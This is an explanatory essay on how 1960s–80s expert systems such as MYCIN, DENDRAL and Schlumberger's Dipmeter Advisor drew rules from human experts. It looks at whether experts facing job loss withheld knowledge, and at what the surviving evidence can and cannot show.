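# What the expert systems era teaches about eliciting knowledge from people facing displacement

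## How expert systems were built, 1965–1979

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field, such as choosing antibiotics or working out the structure of molecules, by applying rules that come mainly from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University built the earliest influential examples between 1965 and 1979. Companies took up the method in the 1980s, and some hoped to do without the experts who supplied the rules. A knowledge engineer questions or observes an expert and writes the result as rules. The engineer's main task is elicitation, which means getting knowledge out of a person by any procedure, from an interview to a worked case.

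Elicitation was slow and often incomplete. Experts may have withheld knowledge, described their work inaccurately, or been unable to explain their judgements. These difficulties matter again now that professionals supply material from which AI models learn specialist work. The Stanford projects are a useful baseline because their experts were collaborators with little to lose, so any difficulty in eliciting their knowledge probably had a cause other than fear of losing their jobs.

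### Rules and the program that applies them

Earlier researchers in artificial intelligence had relied mostly on general methods of search and logic, which worked on puzzles and games. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, explains that on practical problems the number of possibilities grew too fast for these methods, and that specialist knowledge often mattered more than the search procedure. An expert system therefore separates the knowledge from the procedure. Its knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field, and its inference engine is a general program that selects rules and applies them to the case at hand. An engineer can then add or correct a rule, or replace one field's rules with another's, without rewriting the program.

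The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) printed one of its rules, Rule 85, which has four conditions: the culture came from the blood, the organism is Gram-negative (a standard laboratory dye does not stay in it), the organism is rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. If all four hold, there is suggestive evidence, at 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the expert thinks the conditions support the conclusion and can be given without measuring a frequency. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's account of the project, the program prompted for a number from 1 to 10 when someone typed in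 a new rule.

Suppose a patient on chemotherapy develops a fever and a blood culture grows Gram-negative rods. MYCIN starts from its goal, identifying the organism, and works backwards, which is called backward chaining. The inference engine collects the rules that lead to conclusions about the organism's identity. When it reaches Rule 85, it treats each of its four conditions as a smaller problem, which it settles by using other rules or printing a question for the physician. Here the physician is sure of all four answers, so the program records *Pseudomonas* at 0.6 and goes on to the next rule.

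Another rule may support the same conclusion. Rule 184, which Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduced, gives *Pseudomonas* a factor of 0.3 when the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen and no rule has yet established its broader category. If it applies to this patient too, it removes three tenths of the doubt that Rule 85 left:

0.6 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.72

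Small differences in these numbers could decide a case. PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, ran on MYCIN's inference engine, and Feigenbaum published its output for one patient. Two measurements each supported "moderately severe" obstruction at 0.7, while a third supported "severe" at 0.9. The same arithmetic combines the two 0.7s into 0.91, and PUFF reported the disease as moderately severe. If each 0.7 had been 0.65, the total would have been 0.88, and "severe" would have scored higher. Experts found it hard to give such numbers. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, some wanted to look at similar rules first, largely to judge a new rule's strength relative to the others.

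### The knowledge engineer's cycle

Knowledge engineers rarely got a usable set of rules from a single interview. They first had to learn the field's vocabulary well enough to ask sensible questions, then help the expert lay out its concepts in a form a program could use. *Knowledge Engineering* describes this opening stage as the most difficult. One difficulty was that the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too coarse for solving hard problems.

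After that, the expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes, reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until a fault appeared, and they repeated the process. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had run without trouble.

PUFF shows how quickly an expert's knowledge could be turned into rules. Feigenbaum's group worked with a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco on 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of disease, and ended with 55 rules that no medical textbook then contained. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and wrong diagnoses that followed from rules already in the program. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the expert agreed about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and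 on how close a match in severity the researchers required. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time. The agreement figures measure how well the rules reproduced an expert's readings, not whether the readings were right, and the task was narrow. Gevarter quoted a slower estimate for rule-based systems in general, of hundreds of rules, usually after weeks or months of interviews.

### Experts as colleagues

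DENDRAL began in 1965, and MYCIN later grew out of it. In *Foreword*, Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems but noted that the Stanford laboratory behind both programs gave that title to DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan developed DENDRAL with Stanford's mass spectrometry laboratory. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into fragments and records them, and a chemist uses the fragments to work out the compound's structure.

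DENDRAL did this in three stages. It inferred likely pieces of the molecule from patterns in the data, generated the structures that fitted those pieces, then predicted each candidate's spectrum and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the measurements. The chemists' knowledge went in largely as rules about which bonds break. For one compound, knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. Adding a simple set of rules for a second instrument left only the correct structure. With instrument data, however, DENDRAL rivalled human specialists only on a few families of molecules, the ones that its collaborating chemists cared about and had supplied knowledge for.

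The chemists had good reason to supply their knowledge. Feigenbaum reported that by 1977 the project had published 25 papers in chemistry journals, Stanford chemists were using the program every day, and chemists had made most of the recent additions to its knowledge base.

MYCIN had a similar beginning. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote it for his doctorate, using medical knowledge from Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter of the team's account, shows how much the project also belonged to the two physicians. Cohen had brought Buchanan into an earlier computing project, and he insisted that MYCIN recommend treatment as well as a diagnosis. Axline chose its name and recruited junior specialists to help. The team adopted if-then rules partly because the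 physicians could follow and criticise them. Shortliffe quickly turned the rules from each meeting into a working prototype, so both men saw the consequences of what they had said.

The team meant MYCIN for doctors who lacked a specialist's experience, so neither physician was helping to eliminate his own job. According to Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, the expert in the early years normally belonged to the team, received credit in the paper and went back to his own work. She was reviewing other people's projects a decade or more later, but the Stanford accounts support her description.

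### The 1979 test of MYCIN

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a stricter test for meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project: five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

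Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions in random order. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one author was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or thought it was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
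|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

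MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients. Yu and colleagues reported a statistical test showing that the ten prescribers differed among themselves. That doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists, so it is safer to conclude that it performed at their level. The judges' own standards also differed widely. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done, and the other four rated this unacceptable because they would have added a second drug.

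The result is encouraging for elicitation, with two reservations. The team drew the rules from published case series and hundreds of records from three hospitals, as well as from interviews. And MYCIN received findings that a clinician had already noticed and written down, so the test did not cover the skill of examining a patient.

### Correcting a wrong conclusion with TEIRESIAS

MYCIN's builders wanted experts to correct the rules themselves, without going through a programmer. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS for his doctorate. The program kept a record of MYCIN's reasoning and led an expert back through it to the source of a mistake. Davis published a complete TEIRESIAS session from December 1975.

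MYCIN had concluded that a patient's blood infection was due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus*, should. TEIRESIAS then displayed the rule responsible for *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184, which applies only when the organism's category is unknown. The expert judged the rule correct but said the category should have been known by then, since the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

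TEIRESIAS next listed the two existing rules that could have established that category and marked the condition that had caused each to fail. The expert confirmed that both rules were sound and that neither should have applied to this patient, which meant that a rule was missing.

The expert typed in a new rule, Rule 383: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (a bloodstream infection with no other known source) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread the English, turning two conditions into four, and the expert corrected the translation. The program also compared the rule with statistical summaries of older rules on the same topic and found that such rules usually mention where the organism entered the body. It proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, which the expert accepted.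 TEIRESIAS stored a short written reason for the change and reran the case. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the results, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appeared because another rule could now use the Enterobacteriaceae category.

Davis argued that this method gives the expert an easier question to answer. Experts find it very hard to answer "What should I know about the patient?" It is much easier for them to look at one wrong conclusion, with all the facts and rules behind it, and say what they know that would have prevented it. In doing so, they may state knowledge that nobody has put into words before.

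The session is weak evidence that real specialists would do so. Davis had created the error by deleting a rule from the knowledge base, so someone had already stated the missing knowledge. The printed dialogue addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis", so the person restoring that knowledge was the program's designer. Davis also wrote that the method needs "strong cooperation from the expert". *Knowledge Engineering* reports that the infectious disease specialists on the project never used the complete program routinely, although it describes the experiment as a success and says much of the code was reused.

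### The bottleneck

In 1977, Feigenbaum wrote that acquiring knowledge of a field had proved to be "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems, in the sentence that later writers on the subject quoted most. The DENDRAL team had written about the same difficulty in 1970. Feigenbaum gave it as one reason his group had built META-DENDRAL, a program that could get around the problem by inferring rules of mass spectrometry directly from the recorded spectra of known molecules. The program recreated some rule sets that chemists had already supplied and found others for molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. But it needed a stock of cases with known answers, and where nobody had one, the engineer still depended on the expert.

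Feigenbaum argued that much expert knowledge is private because experts are unable, not unwilling, to share it. He reasoned that professions would hardly keep up long apprenticeships, such as the doctorate and the medical internship, if the masters could write down what they know. He added that a second person can bring this knowledge out through patient analysis over many specific problems.

The claim fits the projects he knew, but those projects were unlikely to contradict it. His experts were colleagues who gained papers, tools and credit, so he had few chances to see anyone refuse. His experience therefore doesn't show whether "unable" also describes people whose jobs depend on the answer. Settling that requires separating experts who can't explain what they know from experts who won't, and the word "bottleneck" covers both.

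### Three reasons for one missing rule

Withholding means knowingly keeping back knowledge that one could give. Distortion is a gap between how people do the work and how the record describes it, whether the gap comes from the expert, the questioner or the format. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

If a hospital specialist had never supplied Rule 383, there could have been several reasons. She may have known the rule but kept it to herself so that colleagues would still phone her about such cases. She may have recognised these infections reliably without being able to say how. Perhaps nobody asked her about infections of this kind, or she described the rule and the engineer wrote down the wrong conditions. TEIRESIAS carried a similar risk, because when it interpreted a typed rule it gave more weight to what similar rules usually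 contained than to the expert's words, and so could make an unusual rule look like a usual one.

In all three histories, the knowledge base looks the same. The category stays unknown, Rule 184 applies, and *Pseudomonas* appears on the list. An engineer who traces the error finds the same missing rule each time, but the remedies have little in common. Better interviewing will not get the rule from a specialist who is protecting her position, and a guarantee of employment will not help one who cannot put it into words.

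The engineer can tell the cases apart by changing one circumstance at a time, starting with incentives, and seeing how the gap changes. If the specialist is given a secure post or a share in the credit, and the rule appears when she answers the same questions about the same patients, she was probably withholding it. Higher pay alone is a poor test because it also encourages effort, which may help her recall something she had merely forgotten to mention. Changing what she stands to lose, or comparing specialists who have different amounts at stake, is more informative.

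The engineer can also leave the incentives alone and change the method of questioning, either by showing the expert a specific wrong diagnosis instead of asking general questions or by using a different format for rules. If the expert then supplies a new rule, this suggests that the earlier method distorted the record. The inference is safest when the expert has no reason to hold back. A specialist who withheld a rule in a general interview may find it awkward to deny that anything is missing when the error is on the screen in front of her. If she then supplies the rule, the engineer could wrongly credit the new method with correcting a distortion.

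If neither change produces the rule, the engineer can watch the specialist decide cases. Her knowledge is tacit if her decisions consistently separate patients in a way the recorded rules do not, and she still cannot explain the difference despite being willing and well questioned. Observation cannot establish this without the two earlier tests, because a specialist who is withholding a rule will usually still use it to treat patients. Observation can also show that her decisions are no better than the program's, in which case she has no further knowledge to give. Writers of the period did not always use the term "tacit" carefully. Vlaanderen defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can represent at all, then wrote that experts can verbalise it when asked explicitly or when engaged in the task. Under the definition used here, knowledge that an expert can state in answer to a better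 question was never tacit.

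## Company projects of the 1980s and what their experts stood to lose

When companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s, the experts whom knowledge engineers interviewed were usually employees. They could face displacement, the loss of a job, pay, status or bargaining power because a machine does the work. The risk is greatest for an incumbent, an expert who still holds the job that the system will do.

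Company projects allow only a limited comparison between experts with a lot to lose and experts with little, though the Stanford projects allowed none. Most of the best-known experts were in the later part of their careers, and a system often threatened the work of people other than the expert who supplied its rules.

### Experts who were leaving

Aldo Cimino was retiring from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years when the company acquired an expert system built by Texas Instruments in 1985. Most accounts describe the system as an aid for finding faults in the tall sterilisers that cook soup in the can, but Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, says it was for judging how long to cook the products. She writes that the company "reportedly" meant it to replace Cimino, rather than train apprentices. This is second-hand evidence of the company's motive. She also calls Cimino one of the experts assigned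 to the project, so the popular story of a system built from one man's knowledge may leave out his colleagues.

Cimino's job was ending regardless of what he told the engineers. The people who stood to lose were the apprentices he might have trained, who did not yet have any knowledge to withhold. Familiar accounts rarely cover what happened to Cimino after he retired, or to the program after its first years in the plants.

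Oravec criticizes companies more broadly for treating expertise as the property of individuals, whom they hoped to "can" or "clone", and for giving too little attention to knowledge that people build up together. This view of expertise also makes one person's departure look like an emergency, which gives the company a reason to pay for a system.

In the early 1980s, General Electric's researchers began to turn David Smith's knowledge into rules as he neared retirement. Smith had worked for the company for more than 40 years and was its leading troubleshooter of diesel-electric locomotives. He had been passing on his skill to younger engineers who worked alongside him, but this was slow and reached few of them. In the usual textbook account, engineers interviewed him for several months and had a prototype after about three years. The program, known as DELTA or CATS-1, used a series of questions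 to take a mechanic in a railway repair shop through a fault. Like the expert at Campbell, Smith had little reason to protect his position. The usual story is mostly about the company's fear of losing him, and it reveals little about his own view of the project.

### Al Gilreath and the Dipmeter Advisor

Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, left a much fuller record, because the people who built its Dipmeter Advisor kept writing and talking about it for four decades. A dipmeter is an instrument that measures how well rock conducts electricity in several directions around an oil well as engineers pull it slowly up the hole. A computer uses these measurements to estimate the tilt of each rock layer, and an interpreter looks for patterns in the tilt. In a "red" pattern the tilt grows steeper with depth while its direction stays the same, and in a "blue" pattern it grows shallower.

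*On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems*, a 1984 article by Reid Smith of Schlumberger, includes a simplified rule from the program. The rule applies when a well passes through rock laid down in the sea off a river delta and that rock includes a zone of sand containing a blue pattern. The program then concludes that the sand is a distributary fan, a deposit spread by the river's branching channels, and takes the direction of flow from the pattern. Such conclusions help a geologist decide where to look for oil.

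All the rules came from J. A. "Al" Gilreath, an interpreter at Schlumberger's offshore business in New Orleans. In *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger*, a 2022 history, former employees Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum call him a "legendary oil finder". He was at the 1978 meeting where company managers and academic researchers chose dipmeter interpretation as the first problem to work on. They also considered machine learning but decided against it, partly because there was too little data, so the project depended on an expert.

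Accounts differ on why the company wanted the program. Doug Lenat, who worked on it, told a meeting of expert systems pioneers in 2018 that a main motive was Gilreath's approaching retirement. He said the company was "scared to death" that none of the junior people would do nearly as well (transcript, Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). *The Dipmeter Advisor*, a 1981 paper by Davis, Austin and colleagues, gives a different reason, a shortage of people who could interpret well measurements at a time of heavy exploration. Gilreath was a co-author of the paper, which does not mention his retirement.

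Both reasons could be true, and a technical paper that Gilreath had signed was unlikely to discuss his departure. But according to Smith's article, he was still in New Orleans in 1984, six years after the meeting. So although the company may well have worried about losing him, he was not about to leave when the questioning began.

The team studied Gilreath for 12 to 18 months, using videotape, discussion, sample cases and protocols, which are step-by-step records of an expert working through a problem. Building a prototype took about four more months, and by December 1980 it had roughly 30 rules. By comparison, PUFF's builders had produced 55 rules with less than 50 hours of their expert's time.

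The slow start probably had more to do with poor method than with Gilreath holding back. Smith blamed the way the team had worked. They saw Gilreath too seldom, and some of them came to believe they had picked up more of his expertise than they had. They also spent too long collecting knowledge before they built anything, so they had no concrete way to show him what they had understood. Once Gilreath had a working program, he began using it to test new approaches to interpretation, and the rule base eventually tripled to 90 rules. The method had changed a great deal, but Smith records no change in what Gilreath stood to gain or lose. This before-and-after comparison is loose, because the additional rules also took several more years.

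Smith mentioned another obstacle that is easy to mistake for an expert's reluctance. Experts earn money for their employers, and they bring in less when they spend time with knowledge engineers. If a manager will not release an expert for this work, the system will lack that expert's rules, even if the expert is willing to provide them.

Gilreath's rules also covered only part of his skill. He could spot the patterns in the measurements and work out what they meant, but the 1981 program handled only the second task. Its users had to mark the red and blue patterns by hand, because nobody had defined them precisely enough for a computer to find. Members of the project later wrote algorithms to detect the patterns independently of Gilreath, guided by one member's earlier work on sonar. Smith said at the 2018 meeting that improving pattern detection had done more for the program's performance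 than anything else.

The team also missed another gap at first because Gilreath supplied all the examples. On familiar ones, he did seem to apply rules like those in the program. When the team later gave completely unfamiliar examples to interpreters from around the world, all of them supplemented the rules by reasoning from the underlying geology and geometry. The team had had little chance to see Gilreath reason this way because his experience was so broad that they struggled to find a case he would not recognise.

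This left the program less skilled than Gilreath, its expert. In 1981 Davis and colleagues likened its performance on US Gulf Coast wells to that of a newly trained interpreter. Smith recalled that Gilreath's expertise suited similar geology, such as the Niger Delta, but made no sense in the reefs of western Canada. The program also left interpreters in control, since they had to choose between its conclusions when it drew several about the same stretch of a well. Interpreters were in short supply and Gilreath's own standing was secure, so he had little to fear from the program.

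Schlumberger first used the program commercially in 1984 and sold its analysis at 50 cents per foot of borehole, or $2,000 for a 4,000-foot well. About half the programming effort had gone into the graphics. According to Smith and his co-authors, some clients found scrolling through the measurements on a screen the most useful part. More advanced instruments later surpassed the dipmeter, leaving little use for Gilreath's rules, but the company reused the ideas behind the graphics in later products.

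### Thomas Kelly and the dams

Electric utilities also worried about losing what their veterans knew, and the industry's research institute made this the June 1985 cover story of its EPRI Journal. *Intelligence Captured* (1985) describes a hypothetical control room operator who needs the utility's best expert in the middle of the night and puts a floppy disk into a computer instead of telephoning. An editorial in the same issue promised that the new tools would "reinforce, not replace" human capabilities. But taking those calls may be part of what makes the expert valuable to the company. An expert whom nobody needs to call keeps the job but is still partly displaced, because they lose some bargaining power.

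*The Kelly System*, a conference abstract by Grime, Kelly and colleagues (1988), describes a project at Southern California Edison, which operated 33 major dams in California. Thomas Kelly, a senior engineer in his mid-fifties, had been solely responsible for the company's dam-monitoring programme for 20 years, and the company wanted to preserve his expertise. It hired Texas Instruments to build a program for Vermilion, one of its largest and most heavily instrumented dams. The program warned its user when an instrument reading went beyond a set tolerance, and it offered diagnoses and recommendations for problems with water seeping through the dam.

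Kelly appeared to have more to lose than Cimino or Gilreath, because nobody else had his responsibilities and he might have had ten more years in which to benefit from that. The company gave him conspicuous credit by naming the system after him, and he co-authored the abstract, which made him the system's owner in name. But the company trained its own knowledge engineer to maintain the program and extend it to other dams, so the program's future did not depend on Kelly alone.

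The abstract reports no friction between Kelly and the engineers who worked with him. This is weak evidence that they got on well, since Kelly and his employer were presenting their own project, but nothing in the abstract suggests that he was difficult or reluctant. The abstract does not give the length of the interviews. It was written when only the first program existed, so it cannot show whether the company carried out its plan for the other dams, or how Kelly's position changed once his colleagues could consult the program.

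### Incumbents who helped

Some projects drew on people who expected to keep working. At the 2018 meeting, Peter Friedland, formerly of NASA, described a program that scheduled the refurbishment of space shuttles between flights. Each refurbishment took one to two months and cost more than a million dollars a day. Many tasks could not overlap. For example, nobody else could be in the building while technicians replaced the heat-resistant tiles, because the adhesives were toxic. A "flow manager" planned the work on long sheets of paper along a wall.

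Two flow managers, each responsible for one shuttle, agreed to work with the researchers. The team wrote the managers' rules of thumb into a program that could revise the schedule as the work progressed. Friedland said the program ended the need for weekend overtime and saved at least a couple of million dollars on each refurbishment. NASA gave the team a $100,000 award, the most it could pay. Friedland did not say whether the flow managers received any of it.

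Friedland's account is good evidence that incumbents will sometimes help, though Friedland was recalling a success many years later. It is weaker evidence about experts under threat. The researchers had gone to the flow managers for their rules of thumb, and the program still needed someone to run the schedule. Much of the saving came from cutting overtime, so the people most likely to lose pay were the crews who had worked weekends.

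It is less clear whether the experts behind a later system at Ricoh, the copier company, stood to lose from it. Peter Hart told the same meeting about a program that helped poorly paid help-desk staff, who seldom stayed long, to diagnose customers' machines over the telephone. Its knowledge came from people who understood how to repair copiers, and much of its value came from avoiding visits by repair technicians. The Chicago help desk used it for ten years. If working technicians supplied the knowledge, they were helping to reduce demand for their own visits, but Hart did not say whether they saw it that way, or whether the company cut any jobs.

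The American Express project comes closer to a real test. The company's charge cards had no preset spending limit, so its computers passed unusual purchases to credit authorizers, who checked the customer's records and approved or refused the charge while the customer waited. In the later 1980s the company worked with the software firm Inference Corporation to build the Authorizer's Assistant from the judgement of its best authorizers. The program gathered the records and recommended whether to approve the charge, but an authorizer made the final decision.

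In this project, the experts who had the knowledge did the same job as the people who had something to lose. Even if the program never made a decision by itself, each authorizer could handle more purchases, so the company would need fewer authorizers for the same amount of business. The best authorizers may still have felt safe, or even flattered. The best-known descriptions are poor evidence on whether any authorizer withheld a useful rule, because they come from the builders, who were mainly interested in the program's speed and savings.

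### XSEL and participative design

In the early 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began work on XSEL, a program to help its sales staff put orders together. It already had XCON, first called R1, which checked and completed customers' orders and needed constant revision as the products changed. Digital tried to give its staff a say in XSEL before installing it. The sales staff were still in their jobs, and Digital needed them to use the program. Most of the knowledge about which parts worked together came from product data and technical specialists, so the sales staff were not the main source of XSEL's rules.

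Enid Mumford, a professor at Manchester Business School, brought participative design to the project. In participative design, the people who will use a system help decide what it is for and how their jobs will change. At Digital, a group of sales staff worked with the developers on XSEL's design. Mumford thought this was fair to the staff and also a practical way to get a system that people would accept.

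Acceptance varied from one company to another even without such a programme. Smith wrote in 1984 that people at Schlumberger had taken to expert systems fairly quickly, unlike the people R1's designers had to win over. He suggested that one way to keep experts committed was to work on problems they wanted solved. Mumford's method goes further by giving staff some influence over which problem the project will solve and what happens to their work afterwards.

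A binding say over how the company uses their answers might ease experts' fear of losing their jobs and so reduce withholding. XSEL does not show that it would, because the program was meant to help sales staff with a task that many of them found a burden, and selling computers involved far more than choosing compatible parts. The case supports consulting employees about a tool they will use, but leaves open whether they would give the same help to a project that might eliminate their jobs.

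### The selection problem

The cases sort by the expert's position as follows. None of the accounts describes an expert who gained a promotion for helping.

| System | Position of the people who supplied the knowledge | Who might lose work, pay or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell Soup | Retiring | Apprentices he might have trained |
| General Electric | Near retirement | Engineers who might have learned from him |
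| Dipmeter Advisor | Senior and still contributing in 1984 | Other interpreters, once the shortage ended |
| Kelly System | In post, with the system named after him | Kelly himself |
| Shuttle scheduling | In post | Crews who worked weekend overtime |
| Ricoh help desk | Repair specialists | Repair technicians |
| American Express | In post | Credit authorizers, perhaps including the experts |
| XSEL | Mainly technical specialists | Few people, since sales staff kept their jobs |

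Experts have a motive to withhold what they know only if they themselves have something to lose. That was clearly true of Kelly, and probably of the authorizers and the Ricoh specialists. The surviving accounts of these three systems are short, or come from people who helped build or promote them.

Friedland, one of the pioneers, told the 2018 meeting that "in many cases" the most successful systems began when a client was afraid of losing someone's expertise to retirement. He mentioned a man at 3M who knew everything about adhesives, including how to glue a wound in a hospital emergency room. He also mentioned Campbell Soup, but could not remember whether his own company, IntelliCorp, or its rival Teknowledge had built that system. A former Teknowledge employee replied that Teknowledge had not. These are memories of events some 30 years earlier, and nobody at the meeting offered a count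 of such projects. But several people there had run the companies that built these systems, and the best-documented cases fit Friedland's account.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. When a company's only expert is leaving, the company has an urgent reason to pay for a system, and the expert has less reason to refuse to cooperate. A project that loses its expert's cooperation will probably fail, and companies seldom publicise their failures. Smith's advice to choose problems that experts wanted solved would strengthen the pattern by steering projects away from experts who did not want their work automated.

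Readers cannot learn from the famous successes alone how threatened experts behave, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies start 100 projects, 50 with retiring experts and 50 with threatened ones, and the threatened experts often hold back, so only 10 of their projects succeed, compared with 30 of the others. Now suppose companies start 75 projects with retiring experts and 25 with threatened ones, and the threat makes no difference. If 40 percent of each group succeed, the successes again number 30 and 10. Someone who hears only about the 40 successes cannot tell which case occurred.

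To tell them apart, one would need to know how many projects began with each kind of expert and why the unsuccessful ones failed. Companies rarely recorded this, let alone published it. Some projects outside the celebrated cases must still have had trouble, because handbooks for knowledge engineers included advice on dealing with reluctant experts.

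## Reports of experts who held knowledge back

Handbook advice about reluctant experts shows that knowledge engineers worried about withholding. It is weaker evidence that they often encountered it, since a writer might give such a warning after one bad project, after hearing about someone else's, or after thinking about what an expert has to lose. Warnings are easy to find in the literature of the 1980s and 1990s, but it is much harder to find a case in which someone showed that a particular expert had withheld specific knowledge. Developers who wrote about their own projects mostly described willing experts.

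### Where the warnings came from

One early source is Welbank's *A review of knowledge acquisition techniques for expert systems* (1983), a 49-page work from British Telecom's research laboratories. Vlaanderen briefly explained that once companies set out to replace an expert with a program, at least in part, the expert could lose a job or prestige, and knowledge engineers could no longer expect cooperation, let alone enthusiasm. She referred readers to Welbank's review for the details.

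This is a sensible prediction, but Vlaanderen names no company, expert or missing rule to support it. She was reviewing the literature for a university examination and finished her reading in April 1989. Welbank also wrote a review, before most of the company systems of the 1980s existed, so she could have drawn on few finished commercial projects. When a later reviewer cites an earlier one's warning, a reader may mistake the citation for separate evidence.

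Vlaanderen called *Building Expert Systems* (1983), edited by Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat, the classic handbook. It concentrated on the technical side of the work. She followed its guidelines and listed ten questions for the opening stage of a project, about such things as the class of problem, the important terms and what a solution looks like. None of the ten concerns what the expert might lose or why the expert would agree to help. Vlaanderen also reported common advice, which she credited to the Stanford knowledge engineer Penny Nii among others, that the expert must stay interested in the project. That advice applies equally to an expert protecting a job and one tired of answering questions.

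The most direct treatment came late, in Lightfoot's *Expert knowledge acquisition and the unwilling expert* (1999). Lightfoot objected that writers on expert systems generally assumed that experts would give up their knowledge willingly. He thought this assumption was unrealistic and a possible reason why most expert system projects failed. He starts from the link between knowledge and power in an organisation, then turns to theories of human motivation, and ends with a motivational approach for knowledge engineers who face an unwilling expert.

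Because knowledge is linked with power, even experts whose jobs are safe might have a reason to hold back, since they can lose influence once colleagues no longer need to telephone them. A promise not to dismiss anyone does not remove this motive. Lightfoot's focus on motivation also implies a different remedy from that of most of the handbooks, which tried to improve the questions.

His suggestion about failed projects is much less certain. Projects also failed because they lacked money, management support or a suitable problem, and a badly run project could make an expert unwilling to help, just as an unwilling expert could make a project fail. Companies rarely recorded why their projects failed, so there is little evidence to test the claim.

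### What developers reported

The firmest denial that experts held knowledge back came from Expertech, a British company that sold software for building expert systems. By 1988 it had experience of about 2,000 knowledge bases, including its customers'. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff wrote that his company's experience had never matched some observers' claim that "you will never get experts to part with their expertise". He found that most experts talked readily when prompted with real problems, and that many were fascinated to see their know-how written down. In one experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four common conditions and agreed on drafts.

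D'Agapeyeff had a commercial reason to reassure customers, and he conceded that the evidence for his applications' success was mainly anecdotal. He also added the major qualification that the expert had to be a willing volunteer, and that if managers had conscripted the expert, the project was "very probably, doomed". When an expert did not want to go on, the knowledge engineer looked for a substitute. Expertech could therefore have met a fair number of reluctant experts and still found that nearly everyone who contributed to a finished system was willing.

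The applications d'Agapeyeff described were also fairly unthreatening. A Finnish bank used about 3,000 rules to help its branches decide on loans to farmers, and British Petroleum sent a program for diagnosing burner faults to 30 refineries. Both made one group's knowledge available to people elsewhere. They may have reduced the influence of the specialists those people used to call, but he did not present them as replacements for the experts who had supplied the rules.

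Independent observers watched very few projects. Chan and Benbasat (1991), in *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, followed three in Vancouver because they wanted an account from someone other than the developers. Chan sat in on and taped the sessions for two. One was a program to help lawyers find precedents on how far liability for negligence extends, and the other helped telephone company staff diagnose faulty lines. For the third, on wastewater treatment, the researchers interviewed the participants afterwards.

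The experts in these projects argued, got stuck and changed their minds. The telephone company brought in four local experts for five days, and they disagreed heatedly about how best to handle each type of fault. Chan and Benbasat don't describe any expert who seemed to hold something back. Their account is better evidence than a vendor's recollection because an outsider was present. But the expert on negligence was a law professor who had already published his theory in a book, and the chief telephone expert was a senior instructor who wanted to update his course. Neither had an obvious reason to fear the program. The researchers remarked that experts who agree to take part in such projects tend to be keen on computers and eager to help build the system.

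Surveys covered many more projects in much less depth. *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* (Nwana, Paton and colleagues, 1991) cites a 1989 survey in which British developers did not regard getting knowledge from the expert as a problem in itself. They had more trouble making sense of the material, organising it and representing it in the program. These developers would probably have complained if experts had often refused to talk, but they could not have reported withholding that they did not notice.

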